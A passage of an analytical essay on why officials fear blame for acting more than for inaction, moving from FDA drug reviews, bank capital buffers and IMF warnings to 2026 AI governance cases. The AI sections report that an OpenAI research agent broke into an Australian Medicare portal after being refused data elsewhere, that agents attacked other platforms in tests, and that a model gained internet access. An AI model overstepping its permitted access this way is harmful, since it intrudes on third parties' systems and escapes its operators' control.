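Deadlines have a similar effect. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees to review their drugs, and the agency has promised to decide on most applications by a set date. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) that the main consequence of missing a deadline is criticism, because investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to weigh in. He and two colleagues found that drugs approved shortly before their deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs, although FDA staff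 disputed the data. If the result is right, a public deadline makes delay so visible that it can push reviewers into approving drugs too soon.

Later safety problems are an imperfect measure of mistakes, however. According to *When Public Health Goes Wrong*, Carpenter and his coauthor Michael Ting argue that a drug's withdrawal does not prove that regulators made an error, since the side effect may have been undetectable before approval.

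A scandal can also change whom reviewers trust. *Arbiter of science* (2012) examined 839 drugs that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2004 and found that companies with higher scientific standing got faster approval, and that their advantage grew after a major drug was withdrawn. Reviewers may have wanted decisions that were easy to defend, or they may have had good reason to think that respected companies made safer drugs.

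Most of this research concerns the speed of FDA decisions. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier work, found ten studies that mainly measured how long the FDA took, including all those from political science and public administration, and five that looked at whether it approved the drug. Findings about timing may not apply to approval, or the reverse, according to the review. The evidence that outside pressure changes the timing of the FDA's decisions is therefore better than the evidence that it changes the decisions themselves.

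### Patients who blame the FDA for waiting

AIDS patients were the first to turn the FDA's delays into a public scandal. In October 1988, more than a thousand protesters surrounded its Maryland headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. *Unhealthy Pharmaceutical Regulation* quotes a speaker who credited these patients with showing the agency that it was "protecting people to death". In 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on early evidence, such as a laboratory result, while it gathers proof that patients benefit. Drug companies also wanted faster decisions, so it is hard to say how much the protests achieved on their own.

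More recently, patients have pressed the FDA to approve drugs whose benefits were in doubt:

- In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease. The Alzheimer's Association had campaigned for it, but none of the 11 outside advisers who voted had endorsed the main evidence. Three advisers resigned in protest. The manufacturer, Biogen, announced in 2024 that it would stop selling the drug.
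- In March 2022 advisers voted 6 to 4 against the evidence for Relyvrio, a drug for the fatal nerve disease ALS. Patients campaigned for it, a second meeting voted 7 to 2 in favor, and the FDA approved it that September. A larger trial failed in 2024 and the company withdrew the drug.

In the second case, the company had said beforehand that it would withdraw Relyvrio if the larger trial failed. Such a promise makes approval less risky for an official because it offers a way to undo a mistaken approval.

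A third case involves a drug already on sale. Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. In July 2025, after two boys who had received it died of liver failure, the FDA asked its manufacturer to stop all shipments. Families objected, and ten days later the agency let shipments resume for patients who could still walk. Vinay Prasad, the official in charge of gene therapies, left the next day, though he was back within two weeks. Conservative activists had also been attacking his politics, so the Elevidys decision may not have been the reason he left.

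By then patients were already receiving Elevidys, so Prasad's agency, the FDA, had to intervene to stop its use. The people who objected knew what they stood to lose. In this respect the FDA was like a supervisor who tells banks to cut back during a boom.

### Raising bank capital in a boom

Banks fund their loans mostly with borrowed money, including deposits, and partly with shareholders' money, which is called capital. Losses come out of capital first, so a bank with little of it may cut lending sharply or fail when borrowers stop paying. After the 2008 crisis, international regulators created the countercyclical capital buffer. Under this rule, authorities require banks to hold extra capital in good times and drop the requirement in bad times, so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

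The buffer usually ranges from zero to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. If it rises from zero to 1%, a bank with $200 billion of such assets must find another $2 billion of capital, perhaps by paying smaller dividends, and its managers know who ordered the increase. If the buffer prevents a collapse in lending eight years later, hardly anyone will connect that to the increase.

Financial officials call the resulting tendency "inaction bias". Schammo (2019), in *Inaction in Macroprudential Supervision*, traces it to the mismatch between a measure's short-term costs and its uncertain long-term benefits. Macroprudential rules protect the financial system as a whole, not just individual banks. Lobbying by the financial industry and political pressure often make the bias worse, according to the International Monetary Fund's *Technical Note on Macroprudential Policy* (2025).

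Few authorities used the countercyclical capital buffer in its early years. Edge and Liang (2020), in *Financial stability committees and the countercyclical capital buffer*, found that only 13 of the 58 countries in their sample decided to raise or maintain one between 2015 and 2018. Miettinen and Nier (2025), in *Rethinking Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, report that about 85 jurisdictions had rules for a buffer when COVID-19 struck, but only 17 had set it above zero, and the United States was one of those that had left it at zero.

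Lagaria (2021), in *Releasable and Non-Releasable Capital Buffers in the European Union*, concludes that EU members had a general bias toward inaction before the pandemic. However, a buffer of zero doesn't prove bias. Authorities had international guidance to watch the credit gap, which measures how far lending has risen above its long-term trend. Because the boom before 2008 had pushed the trend up, the gap stayed negative for years in many countries, and Miettinen and Nier say that some policymakers felt unable to act while it was negative. Stellinga (2019), in *Open-endedness of macroprudential policy*, also stresses how hard it is to measure these risks and to predict the effects of an intervention.

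Schammo points out that waiting can be sensible when more information is coming and a measure might cause losses that are hard to reverse. A financial crisis also causes irreversible losses, so the same reasoning can support acting early. He does not try to prove that the bias toward inaction exists, because decisions not to act are harder to observe than actions.

Edge and Liang come closer to a test by comparing how countries assign responsibility. By 2017, 47 of their 58 countries had a multi-agency committee to monitor financial stability, but only about a quarter of these committees were strong. The strong ones had features such as a legal basis, a chair, a voting procedure, and the power to direct other agencies or to make recommendations that an agency must either follow or publicly decline with reasons. Countries with strong committees were twice as likely to use the buffer as those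 with weaker ones, and faster credit growth raised their probability of using it from 19% to 42%. Committees with more members were less likely to use it.

Governments keen on prevention may also be the ones that set up strong committees. Edge and Liang try to account for this by adjusting for how badly each country's banks suffered in the last crisis, and the differences remain. Their results fit the premise that shared responsibility protects people who wait. A duty to explain why a recommendation was declined has the opposite effect, because it identifies who decided not to act. Most committees cannot require such an explanation, and Edge and Liang suspect that governments created many of them to show voters that they had done something. They do not judge whether the countries that raised their buffers were right to.

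### Changing the default for banks

In March 2020 the few countries that had built up a buffer used it, and most of the 17 cut theirs to zero. Miettinen and Nier cite research from Hong Kong, Britain and the euro area finding that this helped banks keep lending. Authorities without a buffer had to loosen other rules. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Fed Gov. Quarles is wrong about bank capital buffers*, criticizes one such change in the United States for letting the largest banks reduce their capital by up to $76 billion.

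The pandemic also showed that a crisis could come from outside the financial system, without a lending boom beforehand as a warning sign. Many authorities have since adopted a "positive neutral" buffer, under which banks hold some extra capital in ordinary times. Miettinen and Nier list 24 jurisdictions that had done so by January 2025, with normal rates mostly between 0.5% and 2%. The ESRB, which oversees risks to the EU's financial system, counted 25 European countries with a positive buffer announced or in force at the end of March 2026, and 17 of those countries followed the new approach. All the changes announced over the previous year were increases.

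Miettinen and Nier argue that a positive default lightens the supervisor's burden of proof. Under the old approach, a supervisor who wanted a buffer had to show that lending had become dangerous while banks, borrowers and politicians were enjoying the boom. A positive default also costs less, because authorities can introduce the buffer slowly while banks are making profits.

Banks may now have to argue against precautions that are already in force. Eurofi's *Macroprudential framework review* (2026), a summary of a seminar for bankers and officials, reports a complaint that it was unclear why certain buffers and limits related to commercial property were still in place. A regulator answered that some countries had not yet resolved their problems and that the continuing uncertainty justified keeping the measures. The same uncertainty that is a reason to delay introducing a buffer becomes a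 reason to keep it once it is in place.

The new default may have large benefits. Döme and Sigmund estimate in *From Official Guidelines to Practice* that if Europe's current practice had existed before the 2007–2008 crisis, banks would have had enough capital to do without government help. But we can't credit the rise in buffers to the default alone. Authorities changed it just after a shock had caught most of them unprepared, and those that chose a positive default may already have wanted their banks to hold more capital.

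### Why IMF economists did not warn of the 2008 crisis

Supervisors who wait for a warning depend on someone to give it. Before 2008, giving such warnings was part of the IMF's job, but from 2004 to 2007 its main message was that large financial institutions were sound. In 2011 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which reviews the organization's work, published an investigation into what had gone wrong.

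Several senior staff members told the evaluators that expressing strong contrary views could "ruin one's career". Staff also saw that nobody was penalized for agreeing with the prevailing view, even if that view proved wrong. In terms of the inequality *p* × *s* × *M* > *F*, they expected *F* to be high and *s* to be close to zero, so silence looked safer.

Fear also depended on who would hear the warning. IMF economists felt they could not speak frankly to the governments of the largest member countries and that their own managers would side with those governments in a dispute. They found it easier to give blunt assessments to smaller advanced economies and emerging markets, and the IMF raised the alarm about some of those countries even though it was short of data on them. In 2006, a warning about the United States would have been more valuable but also more dangerous for whoever gave it.

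Career concerns contributed to the failure, but the evaluators placed weak analysis at its core. Most staff believed that markets would discipline banks and that a major crisis was unlikely in a rich country, and their economic models barely included banks. IMF staff responded that economists had mentioned many of the weak points in Britain and the United States but misjudged how much they mattered to the whole system (IMF 2011). People who believe *p* is tiny see no reason to warn anyone. Still, the two explanations reinforce each other, because an organization that punishes dissent is slow to discover that its shared beliefs are wrong.

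### How far the default explains the direction of blame

Blame seems to fall on visible errors that can be traced to an official's decision. This encourages caution among officials who must give permission, such as drug regulators, and delay among those who must intervene, such as financial supervisors.

| Decision | What happens by default | Error from acting | Error from leaving things alone |
|---|---|---|---|
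| Approving a new drug | Patients go without it | A harmful drug reaches the market | Patients die waiting for a good drug |
| Stopping sales of an approved drug | Patients go on using it | Patients lose a good drug | A harmful drug stays on sale |
| Raising a bank buffer from zero | Lending carries on | Banks bear a cost for no visible benefit | Banks are weak when a crisis comes |

The FDA's enforcement work is a useful check on this rule because there the agency has to intervene, by sending warning letters to companies that appear to have broken the law. Nearly all the press criticism of two of its drug enforcement divisions accused them of doing too little. If blame fell only on actions, most of the criticism would have come from people who thought the FDA too aggressive. Blame also pushed the divisions to act, as they sent letters sooner when coverage was critical and more slowly when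 it was favorable.

Failure to intervene can also end a career. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, mentions Flint, Michigan, where residents drank lead-contaminated water after the city changed its supply in 2014. Susan Hedman, the regional head of the Environmental Protection Agency, resigned in 2016 over complaints that her office had responded too slowly. David Elazar lost his command in Israel for not calling up the reserves in 1973. By contrast, the leaders who signed lockdown orders in 2020 became more popular, at least for a while.

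In each of these cases the harm was visible, and the people it hurt knew whom to accuse. The AIDS protesters could reverse the usual pressure on the FDA for the same reason. They knew that they were ill, that experimental drugs existed, and which agency was blocking access to them. The default matters most when the people whom a delay would harm can't yet identify themselves. Leaver's model of electricity regulation has a similar imbalance, since only the company complains.

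This also explains why authorities cut their buffers so readily in March 2020. Although the cuts were an intervention publicly attributed to them, the banks welcomed it and everyone could see the emergency. Raising a buffer in a boom is harder because the banks object, while the workers who would lose their jobs in a future crisis don't know that the decision affects them.

### Stricter review of actions than of inaction

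American law adds to the imbalance. When a federal agency proposes a major rule, it must gather evidence, invite public comments and estimate the costs and benefits. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs checks the estimate, and opponents can then ask a court to strike the rule down. An agency that decides not to propose a rule faces almost none of this.

Livermore notes that courts can order an agency to act if it has unreasonably delayed, but their standard is so strict that plaintiffs rarely meet it. If someone petitions for a new rule and the agency refuses, judges usually defer to the agency. An executive order of January 2025 made action even harder by requiring agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one.

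These checks make sense if agencies tend to regulate too much, since a reviewer can then strike out rules whose costs exceed their benefits. Livermore considers this view of agencies a caricature. Agencies do face pressure to act, especially from presidents who have made promises or want to respond to a current crisis. But he thinks such pressure is unlikely for catastrophic risks, most of which government is more likely to worsen by doing nothing. For some of these risks, including engineered organisms and advanced AI, he finds no agency with a clear duty to pay attention, so there is no official to question about a failure to act.

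He proposes that the White House office lead a regular review of catastrophic risks, in which every agency would list the dangers in its area and the public could suggest others. The office would then recommend precautions whose benefits exceed their costs. The proposal has modest precedents. Under George W. Bush, the office sent agencies "prompt letters" urging them to consider particular actions, and under Barack Obama, agencies had to review their existing rules for ones worth changing.

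Such a review would raise *s* by leaving a written record of the precautions an agency had considered and rejected. It would not necessarily raise *s* for the president, who has authority over the office and could ignore its recommendations or tell it to stop making them.

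## What early and late action on AI has cost those responsible so far

Livermore found no American agency with a clear duty to watch for dangers from advanced AI. Company directors, chief executives and state legislators have taken most of the action against those dangers, and some of them have suffered for it. Hardly anyone has been penalized for failing to act, but AI has not yet caused a disaster large enough to show what that penalty would be.

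### The directors who dismissed Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors' stated duty was to humanity, not to investors. Four of the six directors voted to remove him: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman was back in charge less than a week after his dismissal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and D'Angelo kept his.

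It is unclear whether the directors lost their positions for being cautious about AI. The board's public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, and it did not mention safety. A law firm that reviewed the affair concluded in March 2024 that the decision had not come from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so safety was not entirely separate from candor. Still, the public could not have blamed the directors for a false alarm, because they had not warned the public of any danger.

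The episode is better evidence about whether formal independence protects people who act. OpenAI's directors had something like the job security that McGraw and colleagues recommended for counterterrorism officials, since no investor or employee had the authority to remove them. That did not protect them, because the employees could leave and take most of the company's value with them. A director who wants to halt a dangerous project now knows that employees can do this, whatever the reason for the 2023 dismissal.

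Sutskever's and Toner's careers seem to have suffered little lasting damage. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded an AI company, which investors valued at $32 billion within a year. Toner became interim head of the Georgetown University research center where she already worked.

### A legislator and the industry's money

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul weakened the bill before signing it in December 2025. By then Bores was running for Congress in Manhattan.

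Leading the Future, a political group funded in part by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $7.6 million against Bores because of the law, according to *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026). That was about twice what his own campaign had raised by early June. Bores warned that the spending would deter other legislators from regulating AI (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, 2026). He came second in the Democratic primary on June 23. The winner was Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly (CBS News, *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*, 2026).

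Bores is the clearest example of opponents trying to punish someone for acting against AI risk, but it is less clear that they caused his defeat. Brown and colleagues also reported that political groups partly funded by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, had spent more than $10 million supporting him. An Anthropic investor had pledged another $3.5 million. Bores therefore had more outside money behind him than Leading the Future spent against him. Lasher had the support of Hochul and of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman whose seat he and Bores wanted. A poll in mid-May put Lasher at 22% and Bores at 20%, with about a third of voters undecided. In a race that close, either the attack advertisements or Nadler's endorsement could have changed the result.

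Public opinion did not protect Bores from the attacks. Gioino cites a survey from February and March 2026 in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. She compares this with gun control, where most Americans want stricter laws but Congress rarely passes them. As in Leaver's model of electricity regulation, the companies complain loudest, and most of the people a rule would protect vote on other issues.

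Bores remained influential after his defeat. In September he launched a nonprofit, Who Decides, which had already raised $10 million to help organizations that Democrats trust develop their own AI policies. He told Gioino that seven major Democratic presidential candidates had contacted him since the primary. Another 16 Democratic members of Congress had done so in the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month.

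The November congressional elections also made the industry's political spending look less threatening. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that candidates backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a clear result by the morning after the vote. In North Carolina, Leading the Future had spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win her primary, but she lost in November after a group that favors stronger AI regulation spent $612,000 against her.

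But these results are weak evidence of how voters judge AI regulation. The cryptocurrency industry provided more than $64 million of the $74.7 million spent on the losing side, all for one Senate race in Ohio. Most of the losing candidates were Republicans in an election that went well for Democrats. AI companies also disagree about regulation and fund opposing groups. In Colorado, a group backed by Anthropic spent $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans, who lost to Manny Rutinel. White describes this as a victory for the part of the industry that presents itself as the AI safety side, and the other AI groups probably did not welcome it.

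The elections suggest that *F*, the blame for acting, is real but uncertain for a legislator considering a bill like Bores's. An expensive campaign and money from the other side are both likely. These figures would not include legislators who decided not to propose a bill after seeing what happened to Bores.

### Chief executives who called for a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued for slowing AI development and proposed a three-part plan for regulating the industry. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favorably.

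The agreement of his rivals gave Amodei some protection, since critics could not easily dismiss him as a lone alarmist.

President Donald Trump rejected the CEOs' call for an AI slowdown within two days. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. He also called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) reports his argument that tighter safety rules could help China overtake the United States, and that Barack Obama and Kamala Harris called for public oversight of AI.

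Amodei also drew criticism from people who disagreed with one another. *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, called him probably the most annoying chief executive in the country. Karpf agreed with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but argued that Amodei should not set the pace. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, had just had two profitable quarters in a row, and was preparing to go public.

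These circumstances make it hard to say what Amodei risked. If a slowdown would preserve Anthropic's lead, calling for one could help the company. But the analyst Dan Ives argued that if Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up. If Ives is right, the proposal could seriously hurt Anthropic. In either case, Amodei kept his job, and his penalty was some hostile commentary and the displeasure of a president who can influence his business.

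Altman's record suggests that a chief executive can change position on AI regulation with little personal consequence. He asked the Senate to regulate AI in 2023. In 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval would be "disastrous", as Gioino recounts. In September 2026 he supported Amodei. He led OpenAI throughout, apart from the few days after his dismissal.

### The fall in chip stocks

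Investors reacted to the proposed slowdown on Monday, September 14. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, reported these changes in share prices that morning:

| Company or index | Main role in AI | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells chips | Down more than 3% |
| Intel, AMD and Marvell | Sell chips | Down 5% to 6% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | Tracks chip companies | Down almost 6% |
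| Amazon | Builds data centers | Down about 1.6% |
| Meta | Builds data centers and models | Up about 1.4% |
| Microsoft | Builds data centers | Up 1.6% |
| Alphabet | Builds data centers and models | Up almost 2% |

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg. If AI progress slows, companies such as Microsoft and Google can cut spending by no longer building data centers, while their revenue from the ones they have keeps rising. Chipmakers would lose sales because they depend on that spending.

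There was other bad news that day. Oil had risen above $108 a barrel, the interest rate on ten-year government bonds had reached 5%, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates again. These could have pushed down share prices in general, but they do not easily explain why Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose while chipmakers fell, so the talk of a slowdown probably had some effect.

But a fall in share prices is not blame. The losses went to shareholders in companies whose leaders had not called for a slowdown, while Anthropic had no publicly traded shares. The market reaction matters more as a sign of who would oppose a real slowdown. Chipmakers and data center builders saw in a single morning what a slowdown might cost them, and they will probably tell politicians so.

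Luria doubted that a slowdown was happening. He noted that the AI companies had not announced a halt to training, and said that until they did, they were not slowing down. His point also limits what Amodei's experience can show about blame, because calling for a slowdown requires much less sacrifice than carrying one out.

### OpenAI's two pauses

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns by trial and error, according to Axios. From September 20 to October 1, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, explains that a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

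OpenAI has not published the cost of either pause. A hypothetical company that spends $20 billion a year on computing would waste about $120 million if a fifth of its machines stood idle for 11 days. The loss would be smaller if engineers could give the machines other work, and larger if a competitor used the time to release a better product first.

The company and its investors bear a cost like this. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have lost a job or been otherwise penalized for ordering a pause, and Altman remained in charge. This is mildly encouraging for a company leader considering a short halt.

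But the pauses were an easy test. The September pause followed a visible failure of the company's own controls, so it would have been hard to call it unnecessary. It was also brief, and training resumed with new safeguards. OpenAI cut its most advanced training off from the live internet and built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. Investors could see the pause as repair work. A company that stopped for a year over a danger its researchers had only predicted would have much more to explain.

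The pauses also show how a smaller incident can make a precaution easier to defend. OpenAI's leaders responded to the September incident at once, without the kind of court penalty that Weil proposed. Outsiders cannot know whether they were thinking of safety, regulators, or the damage a similar incident could do to the company.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

The best-documented failure to control a dangerous AI system happened in June 2026. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. After failing to get private data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance system.

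OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or passwords, though it had read internal files and written a small test file on the server. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the incident relatively minor, but he and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese both considered it unacceptable.

Emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November show who knew about the breach and when. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out much of the sequence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by *The Guardian*, adds some later steps. Dates are in Australian time.

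| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal at about 4 or 5 a.m. |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security problems |
| September 11 | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, find the email in a daily check |
| September 15 | They confirm the weakness and tell the country's electronic intelligence agency |
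| September 19 | The news has reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials |
| September 22 | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| September 24 | Albanese tells the public |

Nobody seems to have noticed the breach for almost eight weeks. OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of past runs, after its agents had attacked several other platforms during tests in July. People at OpenAI then knew about the breach for four weeks before the Australian government did. Marles met Altman in early September and said afterwards that Altman had not mentioned it. The government then took nine days to pass the news from a public inbox to the prime minister's office.

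### Who was blamed for the breach

Most of the blame went to OpenAI as a company, much of it for the delay. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government and had done so in an unacceptable way (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He made the same complaint to Altman directly.

OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account, and accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. People often delay warnings because they want to be certain. Here the delay made matters worse for the company, since a prompt but incomplete report would probably have drawn less criticism.

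OpenAI apologized at the end of September and agreed to appear before a parliamentary committee, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). It sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, instead of Altman. Kwon apologized to the committee in October and described new security measures, according to Lexie White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its first responses "fell short".

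Some experts wanted a heavier penalty. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the computer scientist Toby Walsh said Australia should prosecute OpenAI and hold its officers accountable. He argued that the company could have prevented the breach simply by disconnecting its computers from the internet. Albanese promised "legal consequences", and a government taskforce is considering whether anyone committed a crime.

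A conviction would be hard to get. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in the same article, explained that an AI agent has no legal personality and so cannot intend or know anything. A prosecutor would have to prove that a person or company had the necessary intention or knowledge, even though the agent did something its operator had not directed or foreseen. Everyone agrees whose agent broke into the portal, but it is much harder to attribute the break-in to a person than to the company, so *s* may be low even when the company admits what happened.

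The government's delay attracted less attention. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day. A weekend passed before its staff began to test whether the report was true, and they didn't contact OpenAI for a week and a half. The documents also show staff worrying that the company might announce the breach before the government was ready. Nobody in government or at OpenAI is known to have lost their job over this.

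The lasting result may be a change in the law. The government set up its taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. New standards may require AI companies to report such incidents. That could change how blame works, because the public learned of the breach only after OpenAI looked for it and reported it. Companies have a reason not to look if they are criticized for what they find and nobody checks those that never look. A legal duty to search and report promptly would remove much of the advantage of not looking.

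### Public warnings as evidence in court

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to Claims Journal, an insurance publication, the nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced AI models. They are suing under California's law against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

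The suit shows how the paper trail in the accountability reply could work for AI. If a catastrophe happened, a leader who had publicly described the danger could not claim it was unforeseeable. Survivors would also ask why the leader kept building the technology.

However, this gives company leaders a reason to stop warning, because speaking openly creates evidence against them and keeping the same fears private does not. Participants in *Crying wolf* feared blame for a false alarm, but a company leader may now also expect blame for having warned of a danger that proves real. Silence offers less protection than it once did, though, because so many executives have spoken publicly that none of them could plausibly claim never to have heard of the danger.

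The suit is still at an early stage, and the defendants are companies. Under California's law, a court can order a business to stop an unfair practice or return money to people who lost it, but private plaintiffs cannot collect damages. Even a complete victory for the nonprofits would stop valuable projects without directly penalizing the executives who approved them.

### Why the two kinds of cost are hard to compare

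The people who suffered personal losses, three OpenAI directors and Bores, had tried to impose a decision on others who had money at stake. Amodei and Altman risked far less when they recommended a slowdown or paused their own company's work. If this pattern holds, *F* depends on whether an action restricts anyone, and statements by chief executives are a poor guide to what a regulator would face after ordering a halt. But four people are too few to establish a pattern, and the three directors did not openly present their action as a response to AI risk.

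None of these penalties was for a proven false alarm. The directors lost their seats within days, and Bores lost his primary within about six months of his bill becoming law, long before anyone could know whether advanced AI would cause a catastrophe. Li Wenliang was likewise penalized in Wuhan before events could vindicate him.

The evidence on misses is weaker still. The agent in the Medicare breach read some internal files on a statistics website and harmed almost nobody, so it would be surprising if someone had lost a career over it. The mild response does not indicate what would happen after a disaster that killed thousands of people. Such a disaster could bring prosecutions and dismissals on a different scale, or it could end with no dismissals, as the September 11 attacks did for the CIA.

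Both kinds of restraint can also go unrecorded. A manager who quietly delays a model over a safety concern may lose a promotion without any journalist hearing of it, and a manager who ignores the same concern may be promoted. No one has followed AI researchers' careers to find out how often they receive the criticism they fear.

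## Both arguments applied to decisions to slow AI

Leaders deciding whether to slow AI may have only months to gather evidence, rather than the years that officials usually have before building levees or raising bank capital requirements, because AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress doubled, a committee that met once a year would have to review as much change as it used to see in two years.

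METR's estimate is the main evidence in a forecast from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Less than three months earlier, the speed-up they now infer had a chance of under 4% even in their most aggressive model. That surprise is a reason for urgency, but an official could also take it as a reason to distrust the next forecast. They published quickly and warn that their modeling may contain errors. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years. An AI company sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent of the company.

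Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act. He adds that Anthropic and other safety advocates had mostly asked for modest measures, such as transparency laws, because nothing stronger seemed possible. If he is right about how slowly Congress moves, leaders may have to decide whether to slow AI before any law specifies when they should.

### Four steps of escalation

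Escalation means strengthening the response to a danger. For AI, the steps range from holding a meeting to signing a treaty, and different people decide, pay and take the blame at each step.

| Step | Who decides | Who bears the cost | Whom people would blame for a needless step | Whom people would blame for a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convening decision-makers | A minister, senior adviser or chief executive | Those who attend, mostly in time | The convener, mildly | Anyone who knew of the danger and never raised it |
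| A company pausing its own training | The chief executive and the board | Shareholders, employees who own shares, and customers | The chief executive | The company first, then its chief executive |
| A government ordering a halt | A president or prime minister, or the legislature | AI companies, chipmakers, their workers, and people who would have benefited from better AI | The leader who signed the order | The leader, who can point to advisers, legislators and companies |
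| An international agreement | Heads of government, and the legislatures that ratify it | The same groups in every country that signs | Each leader at home, especially if another country cheats | Each leader, who can accuse the others of refusing |

**Convening decision-makers.** In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about "pacing the frontier", which means deliberately controlling how fast the most advanced AI develops. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for doing so. Because they asked for preparation rather than a halt, an official could call a meeting about it at almost no risk, since the meeting would take only an afternoon of a few people's time if the danger never appeared.

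Anthropic has taken a small step to slow its own AI development. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's November 30 announcement that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of data.) The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what people intend, and to protect it better from theft. OpenAI's September pause followed a failure of its own controls, but Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. Anthropic's delay is therefore a better test of whether a chief executive can act on a prediction alone, though it is too soon to know whether anyone will penalize him for it.

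Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a new model to help develop its successors. Lifland thinks this would do more if the company kept it up, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A chief executive can therefore put a company at a noticeable commercial disadvantage with a precaution that delays the danger very little, though better security may be worth having anyway.

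No president could present a national halt to AI development as routine. Thousands of people would know whose order had cost them money, and investors saw what they might lose when chip stocks fell after the September call for a slowdown. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a law to ban superintelligent AI and temporarily pause advanced AI development, but President Trump has rejected a slowdown.

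Governments could also change the default. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) describes a White House plan to vet the most advanced models before their wide release, and a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a standards body to test them. Amodei wants mandatory outside testing and a government power to block models that fail, which he compares to aircraft regulation. Officials would then have a personal reason to be careful, because they could be blamed for approving a harmful model, as drug reviewers can be for approving a harmful drug.

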